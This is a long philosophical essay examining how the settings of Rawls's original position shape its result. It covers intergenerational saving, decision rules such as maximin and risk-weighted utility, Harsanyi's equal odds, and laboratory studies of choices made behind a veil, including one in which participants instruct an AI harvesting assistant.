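The clearest case of tuning in the book concerns what each generation owes the next. Suppose that when one generation saves 10 units of income, the next receives 15. Rawls's parties know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Their predecessors have either left them something or left them nothing, and they cannot change that. Either way, they will be 10 units better off if they save nothing. Since they take no interest in anyone else, they will agree that nobody has a duty to save. The veil doesn't prevent this, because they can see that saving is a pure loss to them without knowing their place in history.

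Rawls thought this answer plainly wrong, and in 1971 he changed the parties' motives so that each cares about somebody in the next generation, as a father cares about his children. A party who gives his children's gains more than two-thirds of the weight he gives his own will now save, because he values 15 units for them more than 10 for himself. Rawls had mentioned families in 1958 for a different reason. He thought self-interested families were more realistic than self-interested individuals, since people are often devoted to their relatives and hard on everybody else.

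Rawls could have reached the same result more directly by giving the parties a duty to their descendants. He considers this but rejects it because he wants to derive duties of justice from other conditions. But if the parties already want their children to do well, he has assumed, as a desire, much of the duty he hoped to derive. He could also have assembled people from every generation in one meeting. He decides against this because he wants the original position to be a viewpoint that anyone can take up at any time, and he thinks a gathering of everyone who will ever live would no longer guide our intuitions. That reason is unrelated to saving, although the decision created the difficulty about saving.

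People's concern for their descendants also extends only a few generations. Suppose a town can build a cheap dam that will hold for 150 years or an expensive one that will last much longer. Concern for their children and grandchildren gives the townspeople no reason to pay for the better dam, and nobody represents the interests of the people who will live below it in 200 years.

In the revised text Rawls adds a different condition, requiring the parties to choose a principle of saving that they wish all earlier generations had followed. If they choose to save nothing, they must suppose that their predecessors saved nothing for them. If everyone saves 10, they inherit 15 and pass on 10, and so come out 5 units ahead. Only the first generation loses, because it saves without inheriting anything, and Rawls accepts that it may be an exception. The condition also settles the choice of dam, since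 nobody would wish that the builders of 200 years ago had chosen the one that is about to fail.

The new condition is an improvement because it has some moral appeal apart from the result it produces. It resembles the 1958 rule that you must let others judge your complaints by the principles you apply to theirs. Even so, Rawls introduces it together with the family ties "to achieve a reasonable result". His earlier conditions did not produce the result he had in mind, so he changed them to get it.

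Rawls is much less forgiving when utilitarians do something similar. Maximising total welfare over time may require poor early generations to make enormous sacrifices, because so many people will benefit later. Economists can reduce this burden by giving less weight to the welfare of future people. Rawls objects that they are only "adjusting certain parameters" until the conclusion agrees better with intuition, and he takes the need to do so as a sign that they began from the wrong principle. He thinks discounting this way is worse than balancing utility against equality, because equality, unlike a mere preference for the present, has ethical appeal of its own.

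That standard is reasonable, but his two conditions do not meet it equally well. The wish that earlier generations had followed the same rule looks like a requirement of fairness. Fathers commonly feel affection for their sons, but it is hard to see why an impartial choice of principles should depend on this, particularly when Rawls has removed every other kind of affection from the parties.

Rawls adjusted the choice so that the parties would save, and the result told him more than that people should save. He argues that the parties would ask poor societies to save less than rich ones, and would require no further saving once a society had secured just institutions. They would also refuse to discount the claims of later people merely for being later, because each generation could discount the others in the same way. Someone who began with only the conviction that we should leave something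 to our descendants would learn a little from this, though how much is less clear, since Rawls admits that he can hope at most to exclude certain extremes.

### Answers the settings leave out

A setting can also decide a question by making one of the answers impossible to reach. Nozick made this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he argued that whether people are entitled to what they have depends on how they got it. Suppose Dana spends twenty years planting an orchard on land that nobody owned, while Eli spends them fishing for pleasure. Nozick would say that the orchard belongs to Dana because of what she did, whatever the resulting shares look like. Rawls's parties know nothing about their histories and ask only what each principle is likely to bring them. They might still adopt a rule that lets planters keep their orchards, perhaps because it encourages planting.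 But they would adopt it for its effects, and Nozick thinks Dana's claim does not depend on those effects.

Nothing on the parties' list clearly represents Nozick's view. Adding it would not help much, mainly because the parties care about their shares and have no convictions about how anyone ought to acquire them. The veil also contributes by keeping Dana from knowing that she has a claim to the orchard, but even if that claim were sound, she should not be able to write the law of property with her own orchard in mind.

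Rawls could reply that he treats all moral convictions alike, since the parties may not apply any conception of justice while choosing one, and egalitarians must therefore set theirs aside too. That is true, but the rule affects some convictions more than others. An egalitarian must set aside the belief that the poor deserve more, but a party who might turn out to be poor has a selfish reason to argue for much the same thing. No selfish reason takes the place of the belief that Dana earned her orchard. Rawls does have arguments against making contribution a first principle. He points out that the value of a worker's contribution depends on how many others offer the same skill and how much buyers happen to want the product. But this is an argument about markets, and readers can weigh it without using the original position.

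The parties' wants can exclude an answer too. Each party has his own plan of life, expects it to conflict with other people's, and prefers more income and opportunity to less. These sound like the habits of people in a society of competing individuals, and members of a fishing village that owns its boats in common might not recognise themselves. Rawls answers that nobody has to accept more primary goods than he wants, and that selfish parties may still choose principles for citizens who care deeply about one another. The villagers could reply that they are worried about the village. If every young person has the money and opportunity to leave, the boats may soon have no crews, and those who stay will have lost something their own larger incomes cannot buy back.

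By 1990 Rawls had conceded part of this. He described his theory as a conception for a constitutional democracy, and hoped it expressed part of the common core of the democratic tradition. This makes it easier to defend what the parties want, because people in that tradition tend to think of themselves as free to choose their own way of life. It also limits who has reason to accept the result. A villager who does not see himself this way can agree that Rawls's parties would choose the two principles, and still ask why people so unlike him should do the choosing.

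## What happens to the result when the settings change

We can find out which settings Rawls's conclusion depends on by changing them one at a time and seeing whether the parties still choose the same principles. Since the early 1970s, economists and philosophers have mostly changed what the parties know about the odds and how they deal with risk.

Suppose the parties have to choose one of three societies. Each society has three classes of equal size, and each class has a number that measures how well its members' lives go, on a scale that all the parties accept.

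| Society | Lowest class | Middle class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 14 | 44 |

The veil hides from each party which class he will belong to. The three societies stay the same throughout, unless the text says otherwise.

### Four rules for one choice

A party who follows maximin looks only at the lowest class in each society. Its members have 10 in A, 8 in B and 2 in C, so he chooses A.

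Now suppose he knows he is equally likely to belong to each class, and he maximises expected welfare. He multiplies each level by its probability and adds them up, which gives the average because the probabilities are equal. The average is 10 in A, (8 + 15 + 25) ÷ 3 = 16 in B, and (2 + 14 + 44) ÷ 3 = 20 in C. He chooses C, although a third of its people have a welfare level of 2.

A more cautious party might accept the equal odds but give less weight to gains he may never receive. One way to do this, an example of risk-weighted expected utility, is to square the chance of receiving each gain above the guaranteed minimum. In B he is certain of 8, so the 8 counts in full. He has a 2/3 chance of getting at least 7 more, and 2/3 squared is 4/9, so the 7 counts as 3.1. He has a 1/3 chance of a further 10, which counts as 1.1. B is therefore worth 12.2 to him. C is worth 2 + (4/9 × 12) + (1/9 ×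 30) = 10.7, and A is worth 10, so he chooses B. Without the squaring, the same sum would give B's ordinary average of 16.

Another party might refuse any society in which some class falls below 5, and then take the highest average among the rest. That rules out C, and he chooses B because its average of 16 is higher than A's 10.

The last two rules each contain a number that somebody has to pick, and so does any assignment of odds. The next table shows which society wins as each number changes.

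| What varies | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power to which a party raises each chance (1 gives the average, 2 the squares above) | Above about 3.4 | About 1.6 to 3.4 | Below about 1.6 |
| The floor | Above 8, up to 10 | Above 2, up to 8 | 2 or lower |
| The chance of being in the lowest class, if the other two are equally likely and the party maximises expected welfare | Above 83% | 60% to 83% | Below 60% |

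The parties choose A only when they are very cautious or very pessimistic. Moderate caution leads them to choose B, so a reason for some caution does not by itself justify maximin. The exact cut-offs depend on the invented numbers. If the lowest class in B had 5 instead of 8, the parties would choose A at any power above about 2.2.

The rules may also agree. If we raise the lowest class in C from 2 to 11, all four rules select C. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought Rawls relied on something like this by assuming that economies are "close-knit", so that raising the prospects of the better off also helps the worst off (*Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, 1973). Arrow answered that a government can easily break the connection by cutting welfare payments and the top rates of income tax together. And if the connection held, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend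 the same policies, so Rawls would have little reason to prefer one to the other.

### Harsanyi's equal odds

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi restated a derivation of average utilitarianism that he had published in 1953 and 1955, before Rawls wrote about the original position. He imagines a man who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it and would be a minor official under socialism. This is only a personal preference, but Harsanyi thinks the man would be making a moral judgment if he ignored his own position and chose as though he were equally likely to be anyone in either society.

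If a society has n members with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the man has a 1/n chance of being each of them. His expected utility in that society is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, which is its average utility. So if he maximises expected utility, he will always choose the society with the highest average. William Vickrey had published the same idea in 1945, but his paper drew little notice, and even Arrow, who read it, missed the point. Hare's thin veil allows the parties the same odds, though Hare reached utilitarianism through the logic of moral words.

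Harsanyi can defend the equal odds by appealing to Laplace's rule about the two urns, which philosophers call the principle of indifference, or by treating them as a moral requirement to give everybody's interests the same weight. On the second view, 1/n is a moral weight rather than an estimate of probability. A person who gave himself a higher chance of being any one landlord than any one tenant would be giving landlords' interests more weight.

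Rawls tells the parties to ignore such odds, partly so that they can defend their choice to their descendants. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, finds another reason in Rawls's text, which is that the parties should not try to estimate the facts the veil is meant to hide. Rawls does let them use probabilities that have an objective basis.

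Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid assigning probabilities. Suppose someone offers you $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election, or $100 if she loses, and you can take only one offer. Refusing both would be silly. If you take the first, you act as though she has at least an even chance, even if you never thought about the odds. Harsanyi argued that, similarly, a party who follows maximin acts as though he were certain, or nearly certain, to end up in the worst position. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* makes the same complaint and adds that the party has no reason to assume this, since he knows that somebody will get the better positions.

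A single choice of A makes sense if the party thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of being in the lowest class, so it does not commit him to anything so extreme. But maximin would still select A if the middle and highest classes in B had 1,000 each. Expected welfare would justify that choice only if he put his chance of being in the lowest class at about 99.8 per cent or more. Harsanyi is therefore right about anyone who applies maximin to every choice. Rawls applies it only in special conditions, so he has to rely on those conditions to explain why the parties should disregard such large gains.

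Harsanyi also used the point about descendants against Rawls. If the parties gave too much priority to the worst-off person, everybody else could complain that their ancestors had deprived them of an education or a life-saving drug. In the example, somebody who has 2 in C could have had 10 in A, and somebody who has 10 in A might have had 44 in C. The first person loses 8 and the second loses 34, but the first is much worse off. Nobody can decide which complaint is stronger by calculating more probabilities.

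Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a technical mistake about rational choice. He thinks Rawls withheld the odds in order to model autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal odds express an ideal of impersonality. If so, we can use decision theory to work out what follows from each setting, but not to choose between them.

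### Choosing without odds

Even if Rawls is right to withhold the odds, the parties do not have to adopt maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists maximin as one of four rules for choosing without known probabilities. Another is Laplace's rule, which again assigns equal odds and so leads to C.

A third, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes and leaves out everything in between. If the worst outcome gets 80 per cent of the weight, A is worth 10, B is worth 11.4 and C is worth 10.4, so the party chooses B. He would choose C if that weight were below 76 per cent, and A if it were above about 88 per cent.

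Under the remaining rule, minimax regret, he makes his largest possible regret as small as he can. We can measure a class's regret as the most it could have had in another society minus what it has. The largest regret in A is 34, because the highest class has 10 and could have had 44. The largest in B is 19, also in the highest class, and the largest in C is only 8, in the lowest class. Someone who follows this rule therefore chooses C, even though he too is trying to avoid the worst result, which he measures by regret.

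So the parties could choose any of the three societies when the odds are hidden. To show that they would choose A, Rawls needs the other features he gives their situation, especially that they care little for gains above a guaranteed minimum and could hardly accept some of the outcomes below it.

Gustafsson goes further and argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they could assign no probability to being any particular person. Suppose Alice and Bob can live under a safe arrangement that gives each of them 2, or under a risky one in which a fair coin decides who gets 5 and who gets 1. Someone always ends up with 1 under the risky arrangement, so a principle that judges final outcomes by their worst-off member favours the safe one. But before the toss, each of them can expect 3 from the risky arrangement, half of 5 plus half of 1. The risky arrangement therefore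 gives a party a better expectation whether he turns out to be Alice or Bob, and he can see this without knowing his chance of being either.

The argument assumes that the parties are not too cautious about the coin toss. Someone who squared the probability of winning would value the toss at 1 + (1/4 × 4) = 2 and would be indifferent, although a larger prize would make him prefer the toss. The result also depends on whether we identify the worst-off person before or after the toss. If we compare prospects before the toss, the worse-off of the two can expect 3 from the risky arrangement, so the difference principle recommends it as well. Gustafsson, who says Rawls favours this version, attacks it separately.

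Two replies followed in the same journal. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, object that Gustafsson begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for one person is rational for a group. Chung (2021), in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers the examples contrived and denies that they show what the parties would choose. The example of Alice and Bob at least shows that anyone who derives the difference principle must decide whether it applies to people's prospects or to how their lives turn out.

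### Caution inside and outside utility

The example assumed a scale of welfare, but Harsanyi used utility that economists infer from a person's choices between gambles. Rawls objected that these choices reveal only how much someone likes gambling, which has no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 wants the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as he wants to keep the $5. Harsanyi thought that how badly people want things should matter to justice.

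Arrow agreed with Harsanyi that Rawls was wrong here. If utility is measured from people's choices between gambles, it already includes their dislike of risk, so a party who maximises average utility is not indifferent to risk.

Suppose the numbers for A, B and C are incomes, and every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's utility. The society with the highest average utility is then the one whose three incomes have the largest product. The products are 1,000 for A, 3,000 for B and 1,232 for C, so the parties choose B although they have equal odds and maximise expected utility.

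Arrow considered a more cautious family of utility functions, in which an income of *x* has a utility of −1/*x*ᵃ. A higher value of *a* makes low incomes matter more. In the example, the parties choose B when *a* is 1 and A when *a* is 5. Arrow pointed out that as *a* grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. An average utilitarian can therefore get arbitrarily close to Rawls's rule by assuming that people dislike risk enough. Few people dislike risk that much, but that is an empirical claim, which Harsanyi's derivation does not settle.

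Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that a utility scale inferred from gambles might represent someone's choices without measuring how well off he is. If so, Harsanyi would have shown that the parties maximise an average, but not that they maximise average welfare, which is what utilitarians want.

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) puts caution into the decision rule instead. She keeps Harsanyi's equal odds and common scale of utility but replaces expected utility with risk-weighted expected utility. A party multiplies each possible improvement by a function of the chance of getting it. Squaring that chance, as we did earlier, is one example.

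Buchak illustrates the difference with someone who can keep a dull job worth 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of leaving him with 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an ordinary maximiser would narrowly prefer it. If he squares the chances, it is worth only about 3.1 and he keeps his job. Buchak thinks both choices can be rational. Even if he knows how much he values each outcome and how likely it is, he still has to decide how far a better result in one case makes up for a worse result in another. If she is right, rationality alone does not determine whether the parties should choose B or C.

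Buchak then asks which attitude to risk the parties should have. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but help a pulled muscle a little. You might risk the heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice unless you know that he would take the risk. In general, she says, we should choose for a stranger as though he had the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk.

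Buchak does not go as far as maximin. A woman who never leaves the house for fear of an accident may be consistent, but Buchak thinks she neglects everything except the worst case. Parties who follow Buchak's principle therefore give everyone some weight and worse-off people more.

This explains how a party might reasonably choose B, but it doesn't settle the choice between B and A. B wins if the most cautious reasonable person squares the chances, but if he raises them to the fourth power, B is worth only 9.5 and A wins. Buchak admits she can't say exactly where reasonable caution ends. She also lists other possible settings, such as giving the parties the attitude to risk typical of their society, which she reports would probably give extra weight to the very best off as well as the very worst off.

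*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (*Ethics*, 2020) also raises a formal objection to her method. When the results of policies are uncertain, the method can recommend one policy even though every rational person affected would prefer another.

### Risks that no gain is worth

Both Arrow and Harsanyi thought maximin gave absurd weight to small losses at the bottom. Harsanyi's example was a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that he would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of going is death and the worst outcome of staying is a poor job. Under maximin he must stay however safe the flight is, and by the same reasoning he could never cross a street.

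Maximin leads to this choice because it violates an axiom called continuity. Suppose you prefer a good job to a poor job, and a poor job to death. Continuity requires that some gamble between the good job and death is exactly as attractive to you as the poor job. If the chance of death is any smaller than that, you should take the gamble. The axiom requires only that a small enough chance exists, and does not specify how small.

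Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that this seemingly harmless axiom is the real point of dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. He thinks a follower of Rawls would most naturally reply by rejecting it. If life at 2 in society C means slavery, someone could hold that no increase in income is worth any chance of being a slave, even one in a million. That person would never choose C, and could explain why without pretending that they were likely to end up at the bottom.

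Daskal concludes that this reply fails to defend the difference principle, and the example shows the difficulty. Suppose the parties will take no risk of falling below 5. Nobody falls below 5 in either A or B, so the parties can compare them in the ordinary way, and B has the higher average. To choose A, they must also refuse any risk of living at 8 when they could be sure of 10. They must likewise refuse any risk of 9.9 when they could be sure of 10, and so on for every other small step. It is much more plausible that they would refuse any risk of slavery than that they would refuse any risk of a small loss at the bottom.

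Daskal thinks the reply may support part of Rawls's first principle, which concerns liberty, though he has some doubts about this too. He points out that we take a painkiller for a headache even if it carries a tiny risk to the projects that matter most to us. A critic of continuity could answer that people rarely think about such risks when they have a headache.

Econlib's essay finds a related difficulty in Rawls's description of the parties. If they cared nothing for gains above a certain minimum and could accept nothing less, they would choose any society that guaranteed the minimum, and uncertainty would not matter to them. With a minimum of 8, they would have no preference between A and B, and with a minimum of 10 they would choose A. Rawls makes the weaker assumption that they care very little for further gains, but the weaker he makes it, the more a large gain should count.

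The priority of liberty depends less on the choice between maximin and maximising total utility. Arrow noted that if everyone prefers more liberty to any amount of income, a society that maximises the sum of utilities will also put liberty first. Rawls would then not need maximin to rank liberty above income, although he would still need a reason to reject an unequal distribution with a larger total of liberty. The priority of liberty would instead depend on his claim about what people want, which Arrow called an empirical judgment.

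### What a changed result can prove

Gaus and Thrasher's *Rational Choice and the Original Position* (2015) describes the general form of these derivations, in which a principle is justified because certain choosers would rationally choose it under certain conditions. Both the choosers and the conditions can vary, and Gaus and Thrasher distinguish several versions in Rawls's own work. He began with people bargaining strategically, moved to maximin behind a veil, and later relied more on what is reasonable. In *Gauthier and Nash*, Binmore tried to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion while keeping orthodox decision theory and assuming only rational self-interest. So different settings may lead to similar conclusions, though even a small change to one setting may change the result.

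The fact that the result changes with the settings helps Rawls's critics less than they might hope, because the conclusion of any valid argument can change when its premises change. On a flat surface, for example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But if you walk from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and then back to the pole, you trace a triangle with three right angles. This doesn't show that Euclid assumed a flat surface in order to get 180 degrees. A surveyor who wants to use Euclid's theorem does, however, need some reason to think that his field is flat enough.

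Similarly, comparing the three societies shows that someone who prefers A needs a reason for withholding the odds or for extreme caution, and the reason has to be strong enough to rule out B as well as C. He can't just say that the parties should be cautious. He also can't just say that they are rational, because people who accept different theories of rational choice disagree about which society to choose. Without a strong enough reason, a reader who prefers B can accept everything else about the original position and keep her own view. But people who prefer B or C need reasons for their settings too. The fact that two of the four rules at the start selected B doesn't support it, because anyone can invent more rules.

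To show that Rawls tuned a setting to get the result he wanted, a critic needs evidence about why he chose it, such as his remarks about saving. The tuning matters more if changing the setting would change the result. Even if he had chosen unanimity for this reason, it would have done little harm, because a majority vote would produce the same principles. Withholding the odds could matter more, because the conclusion may depend on it.

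Harsanyi also judged settings by what they produced. He imagined two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi said the difference principle would require giving the drug to the dying patient, whereas common sense favors the healthy one. Rawls replied that maximin was a principle for the large institutions of society, not for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi answered that a country must make the same choice when it divides its medical budget. He was testing the theory against a moral judgment about the result, which is what Hare accused Rawls of doing.

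Harsanyi did much the same when utilitarianism gave him an answer he disliked. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown in 1928 that maximising utility over time could require a country to save more than half its income. Harsanyi called this unacceptable and reconsidered how much later generations would gain from the saving. He noted, among other things, that the United States and several European countries had spent huge sums on canals shortly before railways made most of them useless. Later generations might therefore gain less from present saving than Ramsey's calculation assumed. Harsanyi looked for such reasons because he disliked the result, but his motive doesn't affect how good a reason the canals are.

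## What real people choose behind a veil

Hare complained that the parties reach conclusions Rawls can accept because they are "replicas of Rawls himself", stripped of whatever altruism he has and placed behind a veil. He also thought their choice was wide open unless Rawls's own intuitions supplied the answer. The social scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer quoted both remarks and concluded that philosophers should test the veil in a laboratory. They wanted "the physics of morals" instead of the moral geometry Rawls had hoped for. A philosopher who imagines the parties may give them his own views without noticing, but real people can choose something he didn't expect.

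### A guaranteed floor

In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested whether groups behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle and whether they would pick the difference principle. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) extended the work to 98 experiments with groups of five students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

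The students first read about four rules for distributing income. A group could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a floor, or maximise it while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. If it wanted a floor or a limit, it had to name the amount. A practice problem showed how the rules differ. It gave the yearly household income of five classes in each of four societies, shown here in thousands of dollars:

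| Society | Lowest class | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society 1 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 27 | 32 |
| Society 2 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Society 3 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| Society 4 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 21 |

Maximising the lowest income selects Society 4. If the classes are equally large, maximising the average selects Society 1. Maximising the average with a floor of $14,000 selects Society 3, because the floor rules out the first two societies. Maximising the average with an income gap of at most $15,000 selects Society 2.

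In most sessions each student then worked alone on four problems like this one. For each problem he chose a rule, drew a slip that assigned him a class at random, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then talked for about 25 minutes on average and voted on a rule by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters paid the group from a distribution that fitted its rule, and each student again drew his class at random. Otherwise the experimenters picked a distribution at random. The students had not seen the possible distributions, so the veil hid some facts about their society as well as their places in it. They still knew their own talents, upbringing and politics. In some sessions they earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in a text, but they chose a rule before they knew what the task would be.

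Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 reached agreement. The other seven were in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes. Among the 81 groups whose choices Frohlich and Oppenheimer analysed, 78 per cent chose an income floor, ten groups chose to maximise the average income and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, list several later studies that replicated the main result, including one with Korean and American subjects.

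Hare had given a reason to expect this. People insure their houses so that they'll have the money to buy another if they lose the one they have. They don't try to make the worst outcome as good as possible, which would mean paying any premium for a slightly larger payout. Hare thought Rawls's arguments for maximin supported only insurance of this kind. Many of the students reasoned like Hare's householder. One wanted everyone to have "the basic things" and didn't much care what happened above that.

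But the 78 per cent of groups that chose a floor disagreed about how high it should be. Their floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000, with an average of about $11,000 in North America and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. In the practice problem, a floor of $12,000 selects the same society as maximising the average, and a floor of $15,000 selects the same society as maximising the lowest income. Two groups could therefore both vote for a floor but want societies as different as Harsanyi's and Rawls's.

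The students' politics also affected how high they set the floor. Their general support for redistribution, measured by a questionnaire, explained 44 per cent of the variation in the floors. Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat the amount as something the students bargained over, separately from the principle. That is a fair description of the discussions, but Rawls does not allow his parties to apply any conception of justice while they choose. These students plainly did, as when one told his group, "Welfare is not justice."

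We also can't tell how much the veil contributed, because the experimenters never ran a comparison in which students knew their income class before choosing. Students already liked the floor before the group discussion. Even in the groups that went on to maximise the average, members had rated the floor almost as highly. The experimenters did raise the stakes, have students distribute losses from a $40 credit, and, in one version, remove every reference to justice. None of these changes made a significant difference to the average floor, but each comparison had only three to seven groups on either side and could have missed a fairly large effect.

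### Saving the greater number

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, applied a veil to single decisions instead of the rules of a society. They ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the six people, then judged the ordinary version. They were more willing to sacrifice the man than participants who had not done the exercise.

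The veil had a similar effect in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real choice between charities. Marketplace's *want to be fair try ignorance* (2020) describes the charity choice, in which $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. Behind the veil, a person had a two-in-three chance of being cured if the money went to the Indian charity and a one-in-three chance if it went to the American one. Huang and colleagues also tested rival explanations and concluded that the effect did not come merely from thinking about probabilities or imagining other people's perspectives.

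*Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2017) described earlier results of this kind as "contrary to the Rawlsian account." But the footbridge case doesn't test maximin. Somebody dies either way, so the worst outcome is the same and maximin ranks the two options equally. Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes also favors saving the five. The charity choice has the same structure, because somebody stays blind whichever charity gets the money. These results count against the hope that a veil will make people refuse to sacrifice one person for several others, although Rawls designed his veil for a society's basic institutions, not for cases like the footbridge.

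The equal odds also affect the choice. Someone who is equally likely to be any of six people, and wants the best chance of survival, will want five to live rather than one. This is Harsanyi's derivation with lives in place of incomes. Paulo and Pölzler suggest a version closer to Rawls's question, in which the six people belong to a society of 1,000. A person choosing a rule for that society would have a 5-in-1,000 chance of being saved by the push and a 1-in-1,000 chance of being killed by it. Pushing would still improve that person's chance of survival, but by much less, and someone who did not know the odds might fear worse ones.

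A later experiment gives better evidence that the veil makes people more impartial. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, about hospitals that had too few ventilators. Participants behind the veil said which policy they would prefer if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. This made them more likely to favour saving younger patients, and even older participants, who otherwise opposed that policy, supported it. If people's answers depend less on their age when they imagine not knowing it, the veil does part of what Rawls wanted.

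Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, go further and argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. Their argument needs a reason for giving people equal odds, because a participant who accepts those odds and wants to live has little left to decide. The ventilator study shows that the exercise can reduce a bias, and that is a good reason to use it, but a less biased person may still object to pushing anyone off a bridge.

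### An assistant for the worst-off

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, found that people behind a veil favoured the worst-off. The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to know whether a veil could help people choose principles for AI systems. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

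Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with an AI assistant to help. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The four fields held different numbers of trees, and participants earned a bonus for what grew on their own field. The participant told the assistant either to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping players who already had good fields, or to collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Only participants behind the veil chose without knowing which field was theirs.

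In the first study, the odds that a participant would choose to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the much larger second study, they were 2.6 times as high. For example, if 30 per cent of informed participants had chosen that instruction, a ratio of 2.6 would mean about 53 per cent of veiled participants did. The researchers found significant effects in two more studies, including one in which participants had to steer a figure around a field and harvest the trees themselves.

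They found no significant effect in the fifth study, where they replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and had participants compare bar charts. That study had only 235 participants, so it may have missed a modest effect. But the result raises the possibility that people were responding partly to the word "disadvantaged", which, unlike a bar chart, hints at the fair answer.

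The researchers argue that participants behind the veil were thinking about fairness more than risk. In the first study, by the statistical measure used, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in what they chose, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. This comparison is weakened by the fact that people explained themselves after choosing, so someone who had helped the disadvantaged player out of caution could easily call it fair afterwards. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were computer programs, and the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off player. Worry about their own harvest would naturally explain this, although their answers about risk again predicted their choices only weakly.

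Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would keep their choices after learning their position. After the harvest, they gave participants new fields and asked which instruction they would choose for another round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, and had received help themselves, moved to a good field where the same instruction would exclude them. Of these, 66 per cent of the veiled group kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their original field. People who had chosen the largest total harvest and then moved to a poor field mostly abandoned that choice, whether or not they had started behind the veil. Rawls would welcome the difference among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, but the extra round was hypothetical, so they gave up nothing by keeping their choice.

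### One chooser in three experiments

These experiments seem to support three different principles, but one person with a fixed attitude to risk could give all three answers. Suppose she is mildly cautious and weights each gain above the guaranteed minimum by the square of her chance of getting it, as in the earlier example of risk-weighted expected utility.

If life counts as 1 and death as 0 in the footbridge case, pushing is worth 25/36 to her and doing nothing is worth 1/36, so she wants the man pushed.

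Suppose the four fields in the harvest yield 2, 4, 8 and 10 trees. The assistant can add 4 trees to each of the two poorest fields, giving 6, 8, 8 and 10, or 6 trees to each of the two richest, giving 2, 4, 14 and 16. Helping the rich fields gives the higher average, 9 trees against 8. But after squaring the chances, she values helping the rich fields at 5.75 and helping the poor fields at 7.25, so she tells the assistant to help the poor fields.

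In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's practice problem, again with equal classes, she values Society 3 at about $17,800 and the others at less than $17,300 each. She can get Society 3 by voting for a floor of $14,000.

She might seem a utilitarian from her first choice alone and a follower of Rawls from the harvest alone. On the footbridge, the option with the better odds also saves more people, so her caution makes no difference. In the harvest, she gives up one tree on average to protect herself against a poor field. The students could express moderate caution by voting for a floor, but Weidinger and colleagues offered no such option and recommend that future studies include it.

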